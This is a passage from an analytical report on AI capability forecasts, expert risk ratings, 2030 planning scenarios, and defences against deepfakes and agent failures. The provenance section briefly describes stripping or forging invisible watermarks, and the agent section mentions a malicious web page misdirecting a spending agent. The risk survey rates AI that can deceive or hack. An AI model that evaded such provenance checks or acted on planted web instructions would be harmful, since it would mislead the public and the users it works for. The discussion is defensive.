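| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 0.27% in late 2024 | 20% | Superforecasters 8%, public 12% |
| US electricity used for AI, 2030 | About 1% | 7% | Superforecasters 6% |
| Year when the 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | 1.5 hours in April 2026 | 2030 | Superforecasters 2028, public 2037 |

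The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows little sign that economists are more sceptical about AI than engineers, although they are often said to be. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs on every suitable question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce.

The median expert expected employment in a set of white-collar occupations to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The question covered all causes of change, including interest rates and retirement, so the gap is not an estimate of AI's effect.

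The closest thing to a forecast for agents and household robots is a question about three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can book a family holiday and do well-defined office tasks that take up to an hour, and a robot can unload a dishwasher with occasional help. In the moderate one, managers can give agents projects that last several days, the agents deal with suppliers and budgets, and the robot needs no help. In the rapid one, AI can surpass the best human workers. On average, respondents gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%, which leaves about half for the moderate one.

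The institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the first version of the paper reported those percentages as the chance of each scenario. The institute later corrected the wording. An expert who answered 23% for "rapid" could have been certain that most of the panel would not choose it, so the answer did not mean that "rapid" had a 23% chance of happening.

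One later question comes close to measuring dependence on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a June and July 2026 survey that asked experts how much American chatbot users would need to be paid, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median expert's answer was about $450 in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. A few people who would demand enormous sums can greatly raise the average, so it is a poor guide to the typical user. The question also covers only individuals, and a company that depends on an agent to pay its suppliers could lose far more in a month.

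### Capability forecasts were too low

Respondents to the survey that opened on 20 April 2026 forecast the highest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This already exceeded the public's forecast and was only 0.3 hours below the experts', with almost eight months of the year left.

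The experts' median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days to 31 December, implies a doubling every 216 days. That is slower than even METR's long-run average. At the recent pace of about 110 days per doubling, the record would have reached about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. The median expert was in effect predicting a sharp slowdown, though many of the experts may simply have added a cautious amount to the last value they saw.

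One panelist has described making a similar mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded his own forecasts alongside those of other groups. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between, but the faster trend continued. His time-horizon forecast of 6 hours for the end of 2026 was better than the panel's.

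Forecasts about mathematics were further off. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best model had solved 19% of them in April 2025, and the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. Todd reports scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030.

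The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a $1 million prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The middle half of the answers for 2040 ran from 30% to 81%. Sceptics on the panel argued that such problems need new concepts, which the AI of 2025 couldn't supply, and that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

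Todd reports that AI produced a solution to one of the other six, on the flow of fluids, in September 2026. The 60% forecast for 2040 is hard to fault on this evidence, since an event with a 60% chance by 2040 can easily happen early. The 10% forecast for 2027 did much worse. Its Brier score (lower is better) would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Under the panel's rules, however, the same forecast could still earn an almost perfect score. A solution counts only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, credibly reports it, and a majority of five specialists agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without it. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If the Clay Institute reports no solution before the end of 2027, the question for that date resolves to "no" and the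 10% forecast scores 0.01. Several panelists gave low numbers for this reason, so their forecasts may reflect the Clay Institute's caution more than their views on AI.

The missed forecasts on time horizons and mathematics could all follow from one wrong assumption about the pace of progress after 2024, so they should count as closer to one large error than to three independent ones.

Forecasters have since raised their expectations. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely importance by 2040 in both 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their ratings about twice as much as experts did. In 2025 superforecasters had usually expected less progress than experts did, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner.

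### The work-hours forecast against the latest measurement

The median expert forecast 4% for the end of 2025, and the measured figure was 5.7%. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. The figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which also supplies the data for the panel's question.

The forecast for 2025 was therefore too low, but it's less clear that the experts expected growth to be too slow. When they answered, the survey showed them a starting value of 2% from an early version of the research. The researchers later revised their estimate to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues took its midpoint, 4.1%. An expert who went from 2% to 4% was predicting that use would double in about a year. It actually grew by about 40%. Judged by level, the forecast was too low, and judged by growth,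 it was too high. (The question's background text also mentioned a range of 1.3% to 5.4%, so some experts may have started from a higher figure.)

The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 can be compared with two simple projections from the measured values. One adds about 1.5 percentage points each year, and the other grows by about 33% each year.

| End of year | Expert median | Same points each year | Same percentage growth |
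|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| 2028 | None published | 10% | 13% |
| 2030 | 18% | 13% | 23% |

The 8% forecast for 2027 now looks slightly low. The 18% forecast for 2030 lies between the two projections and would require growth of about 26% a year, a little slower than the recent pace.

Most of the growth so far has come from new users. The share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% over roughly the same period. Dividing AI-assisted hours by users, and assuming users work average hours, gives the share of a user's working time that AI assisted, which was about 14.5% at the start and 16% at the end. At 16%, the national share couldn't reach 18% even if every worker used AI every week, so the forecast depends on users doing more of their work with AI, a change that has barely begun. If 70% of workers were weekly users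 in 2030, AI would have to assist about a quarter of their hours.

Traders in the play-money prediction market on the 2027 value put the chance of a result below 5% at 14%, between 5% and 10% at 38%, and between 10% and 15% at 21%. Their prices imply a median just under 10%. The 14% looks far too high now that the measured share is 6.3%. The market is small, and its prices may be out of date.

### Whether the errors run the same way

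The table sets the panel's scorable forecasts beside a few others that Todd graded.

| Forecast | Kind | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Capability | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Capability | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Millennium problem by 2027 | Capability | 10% chance | Solved in 2026, not yet settled under the panel's rules |
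| Work hours assisted, end of 2025 | Intensity of use | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Spending | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Effects on GDP and employment by 2026 | Economic effects | No large effect | No large effect |

Every error in the table is an underestimate, and the errors on capability are much larger than the others. The forecasts about the wider economy have been right so far.

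Timing makes this record look more one-sided than it is. If something forecast for 2030 happens in 2026, the forecast was clearly too slow, but nobody can show that a forecast for 2030 was too fast until that year. If driverless cars are on course for 5% of ride-hailing trips in 2030 instead of the 20% that experts expect, that error won't appear in any table for years. Forecasts with a fixed early date, such as the one for work hours at the end of 2025, don't have this problem, but there are very few of them.

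Other predictions about adoption were too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known public predictions. By September it had settled five, and four were misses. The misses included predictions that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would write 90% of code by that year. The one correct prediction was about a capability, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five is a very small sample, though, and the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

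Todd judges the heads of AI companies less harshly, as only a little too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The two verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true late still counts as a miss on a ledger with fixed deadlines. Todd also cites an estimate that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Even that scenario's revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company making $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

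Firms' expectations of their own AI use were too high in 2023 and too low in 2026. It would therefore be a mistake to raise the panel's adoption forecasts in proportion to its large misses on mathematics. The best FrontierMath score rose about fivefold between April 2025 and September 2026, while the share of work hours that AI assisted grew by only about half between late 2024 and mid-2026. A forecaster who knew the FrontierMath scores in advance and scaled up the work-hours forecast in proportion would have done far worse than the panel. Slow growth in assisted hours also doesn't show that capabilities have stalled.

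### What the questions leave out

The work-hours question may become less informative as agents spread. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming define the measure as a share of the total hours that employed people work. A bookkeeper who spends an hour sorting invoices with a chatbot adds an hour to the assisted total. If she gives all the invoices to an agent that works overnight, the agent's work adds almost nothing. The share could level off by 2030 because AI had stopped spreading or because people had delegated whole tasks to agents, and those two outcomes call for very different plans.

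Small details of wording can also decide whether an event counts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, and 50% by 2030, that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, though many people would call it a restriction, because the models had already been released.

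Unclear wording can make a survey question unusable. The panel asked what share of school lessons would involve AI teaching tools, but so many respondents misunderstood the question that the institute dropped it. The answers would have helped to fill a gap in the evidence on education.

Summaries of the results can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's blog post about when AI would match superforecasters left out nuance in the full report. Good Judgment supplied the panel's superforecasters and has a stake in the answer, but its complaint is still a reason to read the full distribution before quoting a median.

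Synthetic media is the largest gap in these forecasts. In 2025 the institute announced nine topics for later surveys, including robotics, labour, and incidents and harms, but none was about audio or video. Generated songs and films appear in the three scenarios for 2030 only as tests of artistic quality. In the slow scenario AI can write a three-minute song as good as a record label's, and in the rapid one it can make an engaging two-hour film. These tests have little to do with whether people will believe a cloned voice on the telephone.

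The closest forecast to one about deepfakes is of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, or $50 billion and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many respondents cited deepfakes as one reason, along with automated targeting and personalised messages. But the total covers every kind of online crime, including frauds that need no AI, so it can't be used to estimate the number of deepfakes.

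It would be easy to write a better question, such as what share of the misleading posts in Science Feedback's next audit of the large platforms will be AI-generated. Readers could check the forecasts within a year or so.

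## Expert ratings of risk and scenarios to 2030

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about harm from AI. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030.

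### Three rounds and 24 risks

The experts worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries. They gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with anonymous explanations, and could change their own. They did the same in November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks come from a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

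The main ratings assume business as usual, in which governments and organisations keep their existing practices but add no further protection against AI risks. These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | What it covers | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can deceive, hack or design weapons, whether harm comes from misuse or accident | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
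| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states that race to release AI and neglect safety | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People who use AI to attack others | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralisation | AI that concentrates wealth and power in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | AI that spreads false claims without anyone intending it | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

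The order within the table means little, because the severity scores are almost identical and the intervals overlap.

Deliberate deception, including most political deepfakes, belongs to a separate risk called disinformation and influence. Of all the experts, 22.1% named it among their three greatest concerns, which ranked it third. Overreliance on AI, the risk closest to dependence, ranked eighth among concerns but 20th by severity, perhaps because dependence does a little damage in many places, which is hard to rate on a scale of deaths and dollars.

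The experts also rated 14 sectors and found information, national security and finance the most vulnerable. They thought finance was especially exposed to fraud, security flaws and system failures, and health care to privacy loss, discrimination and overreliance. Information and finance also have the highest rates of AI use in the American surveys, so the ranking probably reflects how much sectors use AI as well as how fragile they are.

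The experts judged that AI users and members of the public affected by AI were the most vulnerable groups. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* points out that the people most at risk are often not the best placed to reduce the risk.

### How much weight the 10% can bear

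Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The level below, "severe", still had an upper limit of $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the one for deaths. Together, the two thresholds imply a value of $100,000 per death, far below what rich countries usually put on saving a life. Losses can also accumulate, and five years of cybercrime at the level reported to the FBI in 2025 would cost more than $100 billion, though not all of it involves AI. An expert who added up many small frauds could quite easily reach the "catastrophic" threshold, while one who pictured a single disaster might think that much harm very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues warn that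 small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

The five levels may have anchored the experts' answers. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five boxes might put 20 in each, and the two highest averages in the table are 21.5% and 21.0%. The experts didn't just split the points evenly, since that would give a severity of 3.0 instead of about 3.5. But people tend to put something in every box, which would help to explain why no risk fell below 5% even when the experts assumed extra protection. Later rounds also started with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which made it easy to leave a hasty first guess unchanged.

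A few high estimates can raise an average substantially. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 10.8%, even though nearly everyone thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. The experts in this study disagreed sharply about how many points to assign to "catastrophic".

Selection probably raised the estimates too. The researchers or other participants invited 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey, and others put themselves forward. As with the forecasting panel, volunteers may take AI more seriously than their colleagues do, and here each of them also rated their own speciality. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Estimates from forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one tournament used a threshold of 800 million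 deaths, so the figures aren't comparable. The study's estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. This is weak reassurance, because a study estimate of 10% would count as agreeing with a platform estimate of 1%.

Nor can anyone add the 18 probabilities together. Even at 10% each they would come to 180%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

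1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

or more, since some of the probabilities are above 10%. But the risks overlap. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the outbreak would count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities", and a race between developers might be the reason the AI could help them. If nearly every catastrophe fell under several headings like this, the overall chance could be little more than the highest single figure, about 22%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the overall chance, and the answers they collected are consistent with anything from 22% to near certainty.

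Most of these biases affect all 24 risks, so comparisons between risks are more useful than the absolute estimates. The experts also rated a second scenario, in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, and the chance from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation also stayed above 10%. The study didn't specify the efforts, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

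### Scenarios instead of a single forecast

Scenario planners write several accounts of the future that differ widely but are each consistent, without assigning them probabilities, then check whether a plan would work in all of them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) argues that this method suits deep uncertainty, where more data or calculation would not produce reliable odds. However, scenarios without odds are little help in deciding how much to spend on each danger.

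The British set varies six things: AI capability, access to leading models, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation. It leaves out any new action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against it. The resulting five scenarios run from slow progress to very fast:

| Scenario | Firms by 2030 | Agents | Synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | A small proportion have successfully integrated AI | Limited access and autonomy | Routinely creates false accounts of major events |
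| Open Frontier | A sizeable minority have integrated AI | Often have significant access and autonomy | AI-generated content has caused several international incidents |
| Augmented Growth | About half have adopted AI | People stay involved in most tasks | Not described |
| Transformation Economy | A majority use AI | Carry out whole projects, and people override them less and less | Not described |
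| Take-Off | Most use AI | Carry out whole projects and trade with other agents | Not described |

In the first row, synthetic media badly damages public trust even though AI improves least, so a government can justify preparing for it without expecting rapid progress. Fakes may still be a problem in the scenarios where the table is blank, since the Government Office for Science says that a point made in one scenario may apply to all.

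The column on firms is harder to use. The Government Office for Science says only around one in four firms used AI in 2026, but even its slowest scenario describes AI as widely used by 2030, so "successfully integrated" must mean more than a firm reporting in a survey that it uses AI. A department trying to tell which scenario it was heading for would do better to track what agents are allowed to do without approval.

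The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published a narrower set. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, vary only what AI can do, and don't estimate how many people will use agents or how much synthetic media will circulate. They illustrate each scenario with the length of task that AI would complete half the time in mid-2030:

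| Scenario | Software engineering | Using a computer | Navigating websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Progress slows | 2 days | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Progress continues | 24 days | Over a month | 14 days |
| Progress accelerates | Over a month | Over a month | Over a month |

The last column matters most for shopping agents that use ordinary web pages. If progress slows, an agent could handle two days of programming but only an hour of navigating websites.

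The software column became outdated quickly. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025 and came out in February 2026, when METR's estimate for the best models was already about 12 hours, three times the "stalls" figure for 2030. By November METR's estimate was about a working week, which is just under the two days in "progress slows" if a day means 24 hours and well beyond them if it means eight. A stall is still possible, but it would start from a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

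In one of their variations, general progress stalls, but developers still make agents reliable enough for simple computer tasks. Agents could therefore spread widely even if the models inside them hardly improved.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios and advise governments to consider the full range, although the experts they consulted mostly expected progress to slow or continue. The Government Office for Science offers more practical advice and suggests three exercises. A stress test runs a policy through every scenario to find where it fails. Backcasting starts from a future the government wants and works back to the steps needed now. In the third exercise, governments consider shocks, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an unexpected event.

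Britain's health department has adapted the scenarios, assuming that AI would be highly capable and keeping only the three with faster AI progress. This left out Open Frontier, in which progress has slowed but criminals use widely available models to attack critical infrastructure. That seems a serious gap for a health service.

The British and OECD scenario sets both support planning for a wide range of outcomes, but they aren't independent. Both draw on METR's time horizons, and staff of the UK's AI Security Institute contributed to both.

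### Planning when evidence arrives late

Scenarios are useful partly because firm evidence may come too late. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations in their report, but they favour several layers of protection over reliance on one. They expect some incidents to happen despite these protections, so society also needs to be able to absorb and recover from them.

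The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, describes the same problem, warning mainly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel faces this difficulty itself, because it reports once a year and task horizons will grow about tenfold between reports if they keep doubling every 110 days. It also plans shorter briefs on urgent subjects, which should help.

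According to Onmanorama (2026), the panel found that there are more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines around the world, that hardly anyone tests whether they work, and that institutions for independent assessment barely exist. Governments could avoid some of the delay in learning which rules work by paying for such tests.

At the report's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That is good advice for cheap steps that a government can reverse. For expensive or permanent steps, Bengio and colleagues' warning about acting too early still applies, and it may be better to decide now what evidence would justify them. For instance, a bank could commit to stop accepting voices as proof of identity once cloned voices pass more than one in a thousand of its own tests. It could then act on the day the result came in, without first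 debating what it meant.

### A worked example of expected harm

Planners can also put rough numbers into a scenario. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that people let agents buy things and manage accounts, and count only the actions an agent takes without approval:

expected loss per month = users × actions per agent × failure rate × loss per failure

At the start there are 1 million users. Each agent takes 10 unapproved actions a month, 1% of actions go wrong, and the average failure costs $20. The expected loss is $2 million a month.

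| Change | Users | Actions per agent | Failure rate | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 10 | 1% | $2 million |
| More users | 50 million | 10 | 1% | $100 million |
| More actions | 1 million | 100 | 1% | $20 million |
| Fewer failures | 1 million | 10 | 0.1% | $0.2 million |
| All three | 50 million | 100 | 0.1% | $100 million |

Doubling any one of the three factors doubles the loss, but some factors are likely to change more than others. The number of users matters most here because it starts small and could plausibly grow fiftyfold. In the last row, agents are ten times as reliable as at the start, but the total loss is 50 times as high. To keep the total loss at $2 million, the failure rate would have to fall to 0.002%.

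The result changes if agents are permitted to take new kinds of action as well as more actions. An agent that may only order groceries can waste $20, but one that may transfer savings can lose far more. If wider permissions raised the average loss per failure from $20 to $400 and the number of allowed actions from 10 to 100, the expected loss would be 200 times as large, and permissions would matter more than the number of users.

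The same calculation can stress-test two of the British scenarios, assuming 50 million users and a failure rate of 0.1% in both. In Slow Burn, where agents have limited autonomy, 10 actions per user each month at $20 per failure give an expected monthly loss of $10 million. In Transformation Economy, 100 actions at $400 per failure give $2 billion. Because the failure rate is the same, the whole difference comes from what people allow the agents to do.

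Expected loss is an average, so a rare but very large loss may barely change it. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes all 50 million agents lose $400 apiece at once. This adds only $200 million to the year's expected loss, much less than ordinary errors cost in one month in Transformation Economy. But if it happened, people would lose $20 billion in a day, and banks would have 50 million disputed payments to resolve.

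## Protective measures and how long they take

A protective measure decided on in December 2026 can help by the end of 2028 only if its lead time, the time from the decision until the measure works, is less than 25 months.

| Measure | Lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back before a large payment | Days for a family, weeks for a firm | Estimate |
| Spending limits and confirmation steps for agents | Weeks to months | Estimate |
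| Testing an AI system alongside staff | Days to years | Depends on the number of cases |
| Removing sexual deepfakes on request | 13 months | US House vote in April 2025 to legal duty in May 2026 |
| Fallback for a failed supplier | 6 to 18 months | Estimate |
| Labelling AI-generated media | About two years | EU law of 2024 to duties in August 2026 |
| More retraining places | 1 to 3 years | Estimate |
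| Liability law for agents | 2 to 5 years | Estimate |

The estimates are rough judgements of how long the necessary steps usually take. The two legal lead times are on the short side because they leave out the time between when a duty began and when it started to work.

### Provenance data and watermarks

Provenance data is signed information attached to a media file that records its origin and edits. The main standard is Content Credentials, developed by C2PA, a coalition that includes AI companies, camera makers and news organisations. The signature matches only the exact file, so anyone can detect a later change. But a screenshot does not include the record, and many platforms remove it when they process an upload.

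Two methods can recover a lost record. A watermark is a faint signal hidden in the picture or sound that can contain a key pointing to the record. A fingerprint is a code that software calculates from the content and looks up in a registry. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested both on the same altered images, and at least one worked on 69% of the copies. The methods can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one open standard's fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their originals.

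False matches matter as much as misses, because they attach the wrong history to a picture. The best fingerprint methods recognised up to 75.5% of altered images at a rate of one false match per ten million comparisons. At that rate, a search through a registry of ten million images would produce about one false match on average. Detectors for TrustMark, a family of watermarks, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise checking for the particular key one expects, but a platform that screens unknown uploads often has no reason to expect any one key.

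Google already watermarks all the images its AI generates, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025). Whether viewers learn anything from such marks depends on the platforms. The Washington Post tested platforms with its own uploads in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), as did Indicator in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) and Rijsbosch and colleagues in September 2026.

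| Test | Uploads | Share that platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos from three companies' tools, on five platforms | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten tools, on four platforms | 61% overall, from 41% (X) to 82% (Instagram) |

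The tests differ too much to give a precise trend, but Instagram probably improved. In September it labelled all five files that came from the companies in Indicator's test (Google, Meta and OpenAI), though five is a very small sample.

All eight platforms in the Post's test stripped the provenance data. In September most of it still disappeared, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise files made by their own company's generators. Of the 23 uploads that platforms failed to label, 18 had carried a readable signal, so better software could have caught them. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images because they did not read the metadata field that Meta uses. A platform could probably fix that within months.

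A determined deceiver is harder to stop. Anyone can remove the record or use a generator that adds none, and adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it can remove an invisible watermark. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing record is suspicious only if real recordings normally carry one. Records seem unlikely to become that common by 2031, because people keep cameras and phones for years.

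Provenance data can still help honest people prove that a recording is theirs, which will matter more as people dismiss real footage as fake. But the data can't prove that the content is true, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that attackers can forge watermarks as well as remove them. Labelling only some AI content may even do some harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which such labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

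### The European Union's labelling duties

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that provide synthetic media generators must mark the output in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses a generator to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, these duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. By early December the full rules had applied for only a few days, too short a time to measure their effect.

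Companies had about two years' notice of the transparency duties but very little of some details. Experts started drafting a voluntary code in September 2025 and published it in June 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) came out 13 days before the duties began, and the law that gave existing systems extra time took effect a week later. Other countries could shorten their lead times by reusing these documents.

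By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, and the European Commission (2026) names Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. Its list doesn't include xAI, which makes Grok, or Kuaishou, which makes Kling. The law applies to companies that offer generators in the EU whether or not they sign the code. The Grok and Kling files in the September test did carry machine-readable metadata.

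Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the disclosure duty exempts people who act in a purely personal capacity, which could cover many social media users. The platforms come under another law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest to reduce risks to society. Labels are one of the measures it suggests, but they aren't compulsory.

Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, objects that the rules barely reach the most dangerous users. Russia and China are outside the EU's jurisdiction, and anyone running a modified open-weight model on a private computer can ignore the law in practice. The objection is right about deliberate deception, but most people use whichever commercial tool is convenient, and marks on those tools' output let platforms label much of it automatically. The rules can also have effects outside Europe. Anthropic,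 for instance, introduced a watermark for Claude's text worldwide when it could have limited it to European users.

### The Take It Down Act

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty and runs a website for complaints. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) reports that by June prosecutors had announced a first conviction and obtained a warrant to seize two domains.

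Early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed within a week of the House vote in April 2025. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) estimated how much deepfake activity three other sites would have had without the vote and the closure, based on activity in other pornographic categories on each site. Actual activity was at or above the estimate on all three. The data end in September 2025, so they cover the threat of prosecution and the loss of one site, but not the removal duty.

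Removal has to be fast to do much good. In simulations, *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) found that removing illegal content within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw it, but removing it after weeks or months did not. The Act's 48-hour limit starts with the removal request, so if a victim finds a picture after three weeks, most of its viewers may already have seen it. The rule on identical copies also doesn't cover a picture that someone has cropped and posted again. Fingerprints could find many altered copies but would also produce some false matches.

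Platforms also have a reason to remove too much. The National Law Review explains that the Act protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith, but not one that wrongly refuses a removal request. In most cases a mistaken removal does less harm than leaving up a real victim's picture, but it can do more harm when it takes down a news photograph or reduces an adult performer's income. Platforms could limit the damage by offering quick appeals, and regulators could require them to publish how many removals they reverse.

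### Proof of identity without a voice or face

Live video no longer proves who is calling. According to CSIS, someone used face-swapping software to impersonate Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, in video calls with the mayors of several European cities.

A call-back checks a caller's identity by a means that is harder to copy than a voice. The person who receives a request hangs up and calls a number already on file, never one the caller supplied. This should help because cloning a voice doesn't give a criminal control of the real person's telephone. A family can also agree on a password, and a bank can ask for approval in its app. This reasoning is based on how the fraud works, not on trials. A call-back fails if the criminal has also taken over the telephone number, and app approval fails if they have taken over the app.

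Anyone can start using call-backs without a new law, and many finance departments already telephone new suppliers. If a call takes five minutes of a clerk's time at $40 an hour, it costs $3.33. For payments of $10,000, the calls pay for themselves if they stop more than one fraud in every 3,000 payments. For payments of $50, they would have to stop more than one in every 15, so it makes sense to call only about large sums and new bank details. Banks that stop accepting voices as proof of identity would first need to offer another method to customers who can't easily use an app.

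### Limits and confirmations for agents

A spending limit works best when it is enforced outside the model. If a user gives an agent a virtual card that declines anything over $120, neither a misread instruction nor a malicious web page can make the agent spend more. Permissions work the same way. An agent that can read a mailbox but not send from it can't email a customer by mistake.

Some products offered such limits by late 2026, mostly as an optional setting. The limits matter most when many agents fail together. In the example of a faulty update that cost the users of 50 million agents $20 billion, a default limit of $50 would have capped the loss at $2.5 billion. Users may raise their limits as soon as the limits become a nuisance. A one-day delay before a higher limit takes effect would barely inconvenience regular users and would give them time to notice if somebody else had made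 the change.

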